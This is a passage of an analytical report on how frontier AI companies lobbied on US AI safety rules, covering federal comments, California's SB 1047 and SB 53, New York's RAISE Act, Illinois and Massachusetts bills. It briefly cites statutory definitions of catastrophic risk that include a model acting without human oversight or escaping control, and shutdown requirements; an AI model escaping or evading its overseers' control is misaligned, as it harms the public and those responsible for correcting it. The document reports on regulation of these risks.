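Some scholars worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI comments fit this pattern. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI that had led to a government response. Removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against 101 hand-labeled comments. They then compared six groups of commenters, controlling for comment length.

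Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, advocacy groups and other civil society organizations 2.3 times, and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to trade associations.

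About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, spanning several types of organization, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Papers that had not yet passed peer review made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5% of universities'.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. Their result agrees with the interviews, in which only one of the 17 experts mentioned information overload. But nine of those experts worried about companies withholding information, which citation counts can't show. A business that cites four sources may still base claims on internal knowledge that regulators cannot check. The business group also includes every kind of company that commented on AI, so the averages reveal little about OpenAI or Google.

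Citations do not show influence either. Tran and colleagues could not measure influence because many of the proposals have not led to rules. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, especially from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court.

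A match between a filing and the final policy doesn't prove influence either. Anthropic noticed that the Action Plan matched many of its requests, but the administration already favored more energy and faster government adoption of AI. OpenAI's filing allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so the plan could borrow its wording without crediting the company.

### What happens in meetings

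Companies know that officials, rivals, journalists and their own employees will read their comments. They have reason to match the administration's priorities, which in March 2025 meant stressing competition with China. OpenAI's filing opened with a quotation from a Trump executive order and presented state AI laws as an advantage for China. Anthropic emphasized national security more than it might have for another audience. A request that goes against the administration's known preferences, such as Anthropic's for possible compulsory testing, is better evidence of what a company believes than one that matches them.

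Companies may take different positions in private than in their filings. Thirteen of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, as one of the most important channels of influence. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Readers cannot confirm or refute this claim from the filings.

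Companies also met with officials around the time of their March 2025 filings. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations. On the day Anthropic filed, Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and policy chief, Jack Clark, would meet officials and congressional Republicans the following week. They planned to press for tougher export controls, which were also in the filing. A filing does not record what else came up in such meetings or how the officials replied.

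A few meetings leave a written record. In May 2024, Meta sent the Copyright Office a letter that lists the officials who attended a meeting with the company and describes their discussion of its new Llama 3 model (Meta, 2024). The June 2026 White House meeting on benchmarks bears more directly on safety rules, but the public knows about it only from two anonymous sources who spoke to Axios.

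## Company letters on California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, most frontier developers wrote letters giving their views on SB 1047, a binding safety bill. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat in the California Senate, had introduced it that February. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored it. Unlike comments to a federal agency, these letters all addressed a text that could become law within weeks. California had no frontier safety law yet, so every duty in the bill would have been new.

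### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. No model on the market that summer was large enough, according to estimates that CSIS later used. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological or nuclear ones; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision; or other harms of similar severity.

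Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release or commercially use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so a developer that published its model did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

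From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had met all these duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. This check would have been broader than an ordinary compliance audit, because the auditor might have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The auditor would not have had to test the model.

The state attorney general could sue for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm. In deciding whether a developer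 had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan and how closely it had followed that plan.

### Anthropic's requests and the final text

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as written, and listed the changes that would win its support. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement," the state's power to penalize a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety plan was less than a year old, and many parts had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product. It warned that state agencies with no experience building such models might be wrong and lock the industry into bad practices.

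Anthropic proposed that the law deter catastrophes instead. Each company could write whatever plan it chose, but would have to publish it and be honest about following it. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

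Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst outcomes, since no company can pay more than it is worth. It also depends on managers caring about a distant risk. Wiener made a related point in hearings, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), saying that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

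The table shows the June version of the bill, Anthropic's requests, and the text that passed in August. The summary of the June version comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| Provision | June version | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | No state standard; quality of the plan counts after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care," with the quality of the plan as one factor |
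| New regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | None | No division; a nine-member board, and another state agency writes rules for auditors |
| Penalties | No stated need for harm | Before harm, only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audit | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly audit from 2026; no certificate |
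| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report a breach of the act | Employees who report false statements or breaches of the company's plan | Also contractors, and people who report dangers that break no law |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Uniform public prices for AI models and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |
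| Deleting a model as a penalty | Named as a remedy | Allow a few highly secured copies | No longer named |

In an August 21 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill," which matches the table fairly well. The June version, as the committee summarized it, allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk but put no such condition on penalties. In the final text, Anthropic won that condition on penalties but lost it on injunctions. It complained in August that the attorney general could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred.

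Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits Anthropic with the bill's limit on penalties. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The bill actually treated lying to the state about a model's design or testing as perjury. The final version dropped the perjury provision and required only a signed statement of compliance in its place. Anthropic had also asked legislators to drop terms like "perjury," so either complaint could explain the change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* found that legislators changed the bill partly to calm opposition based on false claims about it.

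Some amendments went against the companies' wishes. Legislators expanded the whistleblower section on the recommendation of the Assembly privacy committee, made in June, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly asked for better protection. Anthropic wanted the section cut back because it feared spurious complaints that leaked company secrets, but legislators kept it broad.

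In its August letter, Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but added that it was not certain. It did not ask Newsom to sign. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, Anthropic described SB 1047 more harshly, as plagued by "prescriptive technical mandates."

### The other companies' objections

Meta objected that there were no agreed standards to meet and that the bill was unfair to developers who publish their models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's June letter to Wiener, in which the policy executive Rob Sherman said the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist." Anthropic also thought the science lacked agreed standards, but concluded that companies should write their own plans and be liable if they failed.

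The complaint about published models was partly justified. The shutdown requirement did not apply to downloaded copies, but the final text still required developers to test what others could do by modifying a model, including by removing its safeguards. This would have been hardest for a company that could not control what others did with its model.

Some opponents predicted that the bill would give China the lead in open models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told reporters that overseas models would overtake American ones within a year if it passed. By December 2026 a Chinese model led the open-weight field, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, but the bill cannot be the reason because it failed.

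Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup. Microsoft also sent a long letter, and KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct* lists it among the companies that lobbied against the bill. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower section. They may not have objected to it, or they may not have wanted to attack it publicly while OpenAI was being criticized for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements.

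Trade associations were blunter. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, published a coalition letter in May that called for California to wait for federal standards and also objected to liability for developers, the rules for computing clusters and "harsh penalties." The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) said the bill blamed developers for unforeseen uses of their technology instead of pursuing the people who misused it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent as "theoretical." But Meta, a NetChoice member, had told Wiener that it shared his goal of developing the most capable models safely.

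The main record of xAI's position is a post by its owner, Elon Musk. On August 26, two days before the Assembly vote, Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to Fortune (2024). He cited his 20 years of support for AI regulation in general and did not discuss any of the bill's provisions. The post has some value as evidence because it broke with most of the industry, but it gives little indication of which duties xAI would have accepted.

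### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI did not send its letter to Wiener until August 21, six days after the bill had cleared its last major committee. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them, while states could handle matters such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centers.

OpenAI's main reason was national security. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon takes expertise found in federal defense, intelligence and standards agencies. OpenAI argued that if states competed for the few people with this expertise, every agency would be weaker. Decisions about publishing models also affect export controls, which are a federal matter. These are serious points, since a state attorney general suing over a model's weapons knowledge might have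 had to argue about facts that the federal government classifies.

But under SB 1047, developers, not California officials, would have tested the models, and private auditors would have checked the developers' work. The expertise argument is therefore a reason to oppose letting the attorney general or a state board judge the results, but a much weaker reason to oppose requiring a plan, incident reports or whistleblower protection.

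SB 1047 also required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it exempted work where its rules would strictly conflict with a federal contract. It would not have applied where federal law, including any later act of Congress, preempted it.

In its August letter, Anthropic agreed that these risks might in theory be best handled federally. But it worried that Congress would not act in time, since it thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. Congress has not acted so far.

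### Venue or strictness

The four tests can help show whether OpenAI objected to California making the rules or to the rules themselves. The first is whether a company would accept the same duty from another venue. In its letter, OpenAI listed three bills it supported in Congress. As OpenAI described them, they would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to AI research resources and fund AI education. None of these aims would require a frontier developer to write a safety plan, submit to an audit or accept liability for a catastrophe. OpenAI also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, stressing its voluntary commitments. The order did require developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but a new president could cancel it, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

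OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 did not say which of the bill's duties the company would welcome in a federal law. Its March 2025 filing asked for a voluntary federal framework and preemption of state rules. The letter alone is consistent with OpenAI wanting strict rules from Congress, but the two documents together make that unlikely for 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI also argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. By that reasoning, a federal law with the same duties would slow innovation just as much, though it would remove the reason to leave the state.

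Senator Wiener said OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state bodies enforcing the safety plans, though it did not say what was wrong with the plans.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (August 2024) called for a national approach and said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair SB 1047. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* later said that the Chamber would support safety frameworks that "do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves." That condition would also rule out SB 1047's duties in a federal law, so the Chamber's main objection was to the bill's substance.

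The second test compares companies' positions on the same bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. Meta publishes its models, which partly explains its opposition. Publishing models does not explain why OpenAI and Google opposed the bill and Anthropic did not, since all three sold access to models they controlled. The bill's central requirement was a safety plan, which all three had already adopted voluntarily. The bill would have added outside checks on those plans and court penalties for failures, which is the most likely reason OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic accepted both additions in principle after the bill was amended, though it wanted the state to use its powers sparingly.

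No patchwork of state safety laws for frontier models existed in 2024, but companies could reasonably fear that one was coming, as carmakers had in the 1960s. Still, SB 1047 was the only binding proposal available, so opposing it meant, in practice, keeping safety rules voluntary for the time being.

The third test, timing, somewhat favors Anthropic. It became more favorable to the bill a week before the floor votes, when support could help most. OpenAI announced its opposition at the same stage, after several months of talks with Wiener's staff. If OpenAI objected only to the venue, it could have said so in February, since the bill was a state bill from the start, though it may have hoped that amendments would solve its problems or that the bill would die in committee.

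On the fourth test, how much a company would give up by supporting the bill, the evidence for Anthropic is mixed. It already had a safety plan and said that the bill was a feasible burden for "companies like ours." It also noted that some rivals had no plan, so the law would have forced them to catch up. Nearly every change it requested would have made the bill less demanding. But it accepted a liability it did not clearly face before, and it broke with most of its industry before the governor had decided whether to sign.

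### Employees who disagreed

On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to support the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The signers from OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their current or former employer.

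OpenAI's case against the bill rested partly on voluntary commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told CalMatters that the company should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately" when money and power were at stake. As an example, he said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the required approval. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees who raised concerns.

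It is doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented this incident or led an employee to report it promptly, as Kokotajlo believed it would. According to CSIS's figures, OpenAI trained no model above 10^26 operations until GPT-4.5, so the duty to follow a safety plan would not have applied in 2022. The whistleblower section covered smaller models, but only if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The incident is better evidence that voluntary procedures can fail than that this bill would have fixed them.

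### Newsom's veto

Both chambers passed the bill by the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not accept OpenAI's argument about who should regulate. He disagreed with the view that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

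Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, even if no one was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

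The first objection implies covering more models, while the second implies covering fewer uses. The second also fits the bill's subject poorly, because a rule based on where companies deploy AI could miss someone who used an ordinary chatbot to help make a biological weapon. That person would not be using it in a "high-risk environment" such as a hospital or a power plant.

Newsom's focus on how AI is used is closer to the Chamber's position than to OpenAI's, but his veto message doesn't show whether lobbying persuaded him. Influential people outside the industry also opposed the bill. Members of California's congressional delegation, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged a veto, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker on August 19 that the amended bill still had "substantial problems."

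## Positions on state laws since 2025

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a much less strict bill by the same senator. New York and Illinois then enacted similar laws, and in July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter version that is not yet law. All four require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. They differ mainly in who checks the company's work, so a company that supports one and opposes another shows roughly how much checking it will accept.

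| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026 | In negotiation with the House |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None added | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2027 |
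| Independent evaluation | None | None | None | At least every 120 days |

The plans must address "catastrophic risk," which California and New York define identically, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaping control.

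### California's SB 53

SB 53 lets each company set the standards in its safety plan, but the plan must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. Gluck notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires any particular test.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own plan, but the fine is capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $200 million of computing.

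CSIS reports that legislators amended the bill in July 2025 to require hiring outside auditors, but removed that requirement from the final text.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's position is harder to date. In a spring 2026 interview with Politico, OpenAI's Chris Lehane counted the law among the company's successes. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken it, and Politico reports that the company subpoenaed Calvin over his work on the law.

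Both accounts can be true, because a company can press for a weaker bill and then welcome the result. In March 2025, while SB 53 was in the Legislature, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. Its clear praise for the law dates from 2026, when opposing it would have achieved little. That praise is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted than Anthropic's endorsement is of what Anthropic wanted.

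### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Besides banning the release of unreasonably risky models, it covered more kinds of incident and set higher fines, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* put the fines at up to $30 million.

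Governor Hochul negotiated with the RAISE Act's sponsors to bring its text close to SB 53 and signed it on December 19, 2025. The agreed changes required a second bill, which legislators introduced on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

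In some respects New York still requires more than California. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their major owners and share the cost of a new oversight office. That office can add transparency duties by regulation, so New York's rules could diverge from California's even if the Legislature doesn't amend the act.

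Accounts conflict over whether New York ever passed an audit requirement. eWeek listed third-party audits among the duties in the June 2025 bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also says the bill required audits, and attributes the loss of that requirement to months of heavy industry influence. The Carnegie Endowment, comparing state bills in July 2025, found an audit requirement in Michigan's bill but not in New York's. Phillips-Robins and Singer do not mention audits when they list what Hochul's negotiations removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says only that earlier drafts had an audit requirement.

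Legislators most likely dropped the audit before the June vote. If so, lobbying the governor cannot explain why it was removed. The law as it stands requires no audit. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who co-wrote the law, introduced a bill to add a yearly one. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would have an outsider check whether a developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether the company's public statements about risk matched the findings.

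Lehane and Calvin both credit OpenAI with influence over the final RAISE Act. Calvin told Politico that the company watered it down by pressing Hochul to copy California. Lehane said that OpenAI had done particularly well with governors, whose offices are where "the proverbial buck stops." Both had a motive to overstate the company's influence, Lehane as a lobbyist claiming a win and Calvin as a critic assigning blame. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interest had shaped the governor's AI decisions, and Hochul's did not reply.

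Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that Hochul saw California's model as less likely to provoke the industry. She could have concluded this from watching the fight over SB 1047, even if OpenAI never lobbied her directly.

### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI supported two Illinois bills that seem to have opposite aims. SB 3444 would have limited when people could sue AI developers over mass harm, and SB 315 required developers to undergo yearly audits.

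Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes a bill that would limit an AI developer's liability if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. The limit would cover disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

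Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 200 people, and a court finds that the developer was careless but not reckless. The victims' families might win damages under ordinary negligence law, but they would lose under SB 3444 if the developer had published its reports.

Offering companies a shield in exchange for publishing reports can reasonably be defended as a way to encourage publication. But California already required the large developers to publish such reports, so the Illinois bill would have rewarded them for something they already had to do. OpenAI said the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting Illinois residents and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would have stopped applying if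 Congress passed an overlapping law.

Within weeks OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which requires only a compliance audit. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's supporters, who complained that AI companies "grade their own homework." Under SB 315 an outside auditor checks the company's compliance, but the company still sets the standards it is checked against.

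The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that this arrangement is weak because several developers' plans contain sentences such as "we may also solicit external expert input." An auditor cannot find a company in breach of such a sentence, because it doesn't commit the company to do anything.

Anthropic supported the bill too. Three technology groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors and no agreed methods or safety standards. The NYU center considers this objection weak because the audits do not begin until 2028 and demand for them will lead people to become auditors.

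clawdbytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026) called OpenAI's support for SB 315 a notable shift for a company that "once pushed for legal shields." The two endorsements came about a month apart, however, and they are compatible. An audit makes a company show that it followed its procedures, while liability makes it pay when the procedures were not good enough. OpenAI accepted the first and sought protection from the second, as it had in its March 2025 filing to the White House. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, by contrast, had offered to accept some liability.

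Still, the audit was a concession. Calvin, a critic of OpenAI's lobbying, told Politico he would have expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits, like California's and New York's. He called its earlier state work "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its approach in Illinois seemed to be a deliberate reset.

### Two strategies for the states

OpenAI calls its approach reverse federalism. Lehane told Politico that, with Congress deadlocked, the company wants big states to "mirror each other" and so "de facto create a national standard." He expected Democratic states to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, and thought the open question was "what kind" of rules they would pass.

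Lehane said he had copied the plan from the technology industry's work on data privacy. Its lobbyists won near-identical privacy laws in many states, while Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates widely regard those state laws as giveaways to the industry, mainly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI, by contrast, was asking for relatively strong rules.

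In his July 2026 essay, Lehane said every state's law should require a published safety plan with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that going beyond these requirements risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He was happy for states to experiment in other areas, such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education.

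Lehane wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements, but only Illinois requires audits. If OpenAI wants the three laws to match, it should want California and New York to require audits too. Gounardes's bill would do that in New York, so OpenAI's position on it would help show whether the company wants matching laws or only wants to avoid stricter ones.

Anthropic has backed increasingly strict state proposals, supporting a published plan in California, then a compliance audit in Illinois, then independent evaluation in Massachusetts. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), Anthropic's position is that states should adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard. In a post, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country."

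Anthropic initially asked for less. In 2025 it published a model law for legislators at any level of government. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found this one to be one of the two lightest. It was also the only one without security measures to protect models from theft. Anthropic's endorsements fit two explanations. It may have changed its mind as models grew more capable, or it may have asked at each stage for slightly more than the last state had accepted.

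Under Anthropic's strategy, a single state legislature can raise the standard for the whole country, because developers tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The other strategy, passing matching laws across states, prevents this. Nobody could tell the two strategies apart until the summer of 2026, because both led to support for SB 315.

### What Massachusetts proposed

The Massachusetts provision is part of a large economic development bill. In the Massachusetts Senate committee's draft, *Senate No. 3178* (2026), the AI chapter comes directly before a section on health inspections for food trucks, and the bill elsewhere sets aside $75 million in grants for AI projects. As drafted on July 16, the AI chapter closely followed SB 53, but it used New York's fines and did not require outside checks.

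The outside checks came a week later, in an amendment that Senator Rush offered. As the Massachusetts Legislature published it, the amendment would create three linked duties:

1. At least every 180 days, a large developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models. The report must cover models in internal use if they are much more capable than anything the company has released, and must show enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion.
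2. Once a year, an outsider audits whether the company has "substantially complied" with its plan and disclosure duties. The risk report is outside this audit.
3. Within 30 days of each risk report, and at least every 120 days, the company engages an outsider to evaluate the risks themselves.

The company must give the evaluator access to its most capable models and to unredacted documents, and the evaluator can question the company. The evaluator must then state whether it disagrees with any of the company's claims, including its claim about the overall level of risk, and judge how far the models can automate AI research. It must publish its report within 30 days of delivering it. The company may pay the evaluator at market rates but cannot tie payment to the result.

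A 120-day limit means at least three evaluations a year, compared with one audit in Illinois. But the state could not use the findings to halt a model. The findings would put pressure on companies mainly through publicity, and perhaps through another clause in the chapter, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an evaluator publicly contradicted a company's claim that a model was safe, the attorney general would have a starting point for a case, although the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

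### The objections

On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. It said Massachusetts should copy Illinois, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google also opposed the evaluation requirement. Drecksler's summary gives no position for Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

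Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Some differences among state laws, such as their incident deadlines, do cause confusion, and Massachusetts would add another office for developers to report to.

The Massachusetts evaluation requirement doesn't conflict with Illinois law. A company could comply with both states' laws by meeting all the Massachusetts requirements, and one yearly audit might satisfy both, since both require a judgment on whether the developer has "substantially complied." The extra work comes from Massachusetts being stricter, not from the two laws being inconsistent. Fowler's own comparison also describes a difference in thoroughness. He likened the Illinois audit to a car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart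 and putting it back together.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The amendment does not require a release to wait for an evaluation, and evaluations follow a separate schedule. Any delay would have to come indirectly, from evaluators taking up the safety staff's time or from executives holding a model back rather than releasing it just before a critical report.

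The argument for leaving evaluation to the federal government, which OpenAI also made against SB 1047, is stronger, since a private evaluator in Boston probably lacks classified information about weapons. But the amendment lets companies require secure, on-site review and redact the published reports for national security. Federal and state evaluations could also coexist, and no federal law requires an evaluation today.

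According to Drecksler, Google objected that no testing standards exist, so results and compliance would both be uncertain. Google is right about results, because two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. A harsh report based on a poor method could also damage a company. The bill's timing makes this worse, because the evaluation duty could start in January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to set standards for evaluators.

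Google's objection about compliance is weaker. A company complies with the bill by hiring a qualified evaluator, giving it access and linking to its report, whatever the report concludes. The objection therefore fits well with Yew and Judge's account of how companies hold off binding rules.

The split is informative because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses and both supported the Illinois audit. They took different positions on whether outsiders should evaluate the models themselves rather than the companies' paperwork. Anthropic may have calculated that evaluations would burden its rivals more, or it may value a reputation for caution. Even so, it would have to give its strongest models to evaluators who could publicly disagree with it.

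### The bill's fate in conference

The AI provisions reached negotiators in a weak position. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its economic development bill 148 to 2 on July 8, with nothing in it about frontier AI. The Senate replaced the text with its own on July 24, and on July 30 the chambers appointed a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to settle the differences.

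Conference committees no longer have to finish by July 31, because new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions on these bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The limit is now the end of the session on January 5, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies.

The committee had still not agreed by early December. Representative Aaron Michlewitz, who leads for the House, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Michlewitz is one of the two House leaders who received donations from Anthropic employees in August. Finegold, the provision's sponsor, also sits on the committee.

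Opponents can block the AI section without winning a vote if House negotiators insist on a text that omits it or the whole package runs out of time. To keep the section, supporters need both chambers to accept one final version that includes it, and senators may be willing to trade it for something else in a bill full of grants and housing measures.

Governor Maura Healey must also agree. Her original economic development proposal contained no AI safeguards. In September she called for federal rules, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (2026). Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul had been particularly sensitive to the effect of strict laws on their states' AI economies. Healey has similar reasons to be, since she is trying to attract AI companies to Massachusetts.

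Finegold, the provision's sponsor, wants federal rules too, so a company's call for them does not settle whether it supports the provision. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported in October that he said at an Axios event that federal regulation should be the priority but that states should step in. The stage backdrop carried Anthropic's logo next to Axios's. A company can promote a bill through such an event, which may not appear in any lobbying register.

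### OpenAI's September endorsements

In September 2026 OpenAI backed four more California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. SB 813 would create a framework for independent AI safety assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make AI models follow federal screening standards against biological threats.

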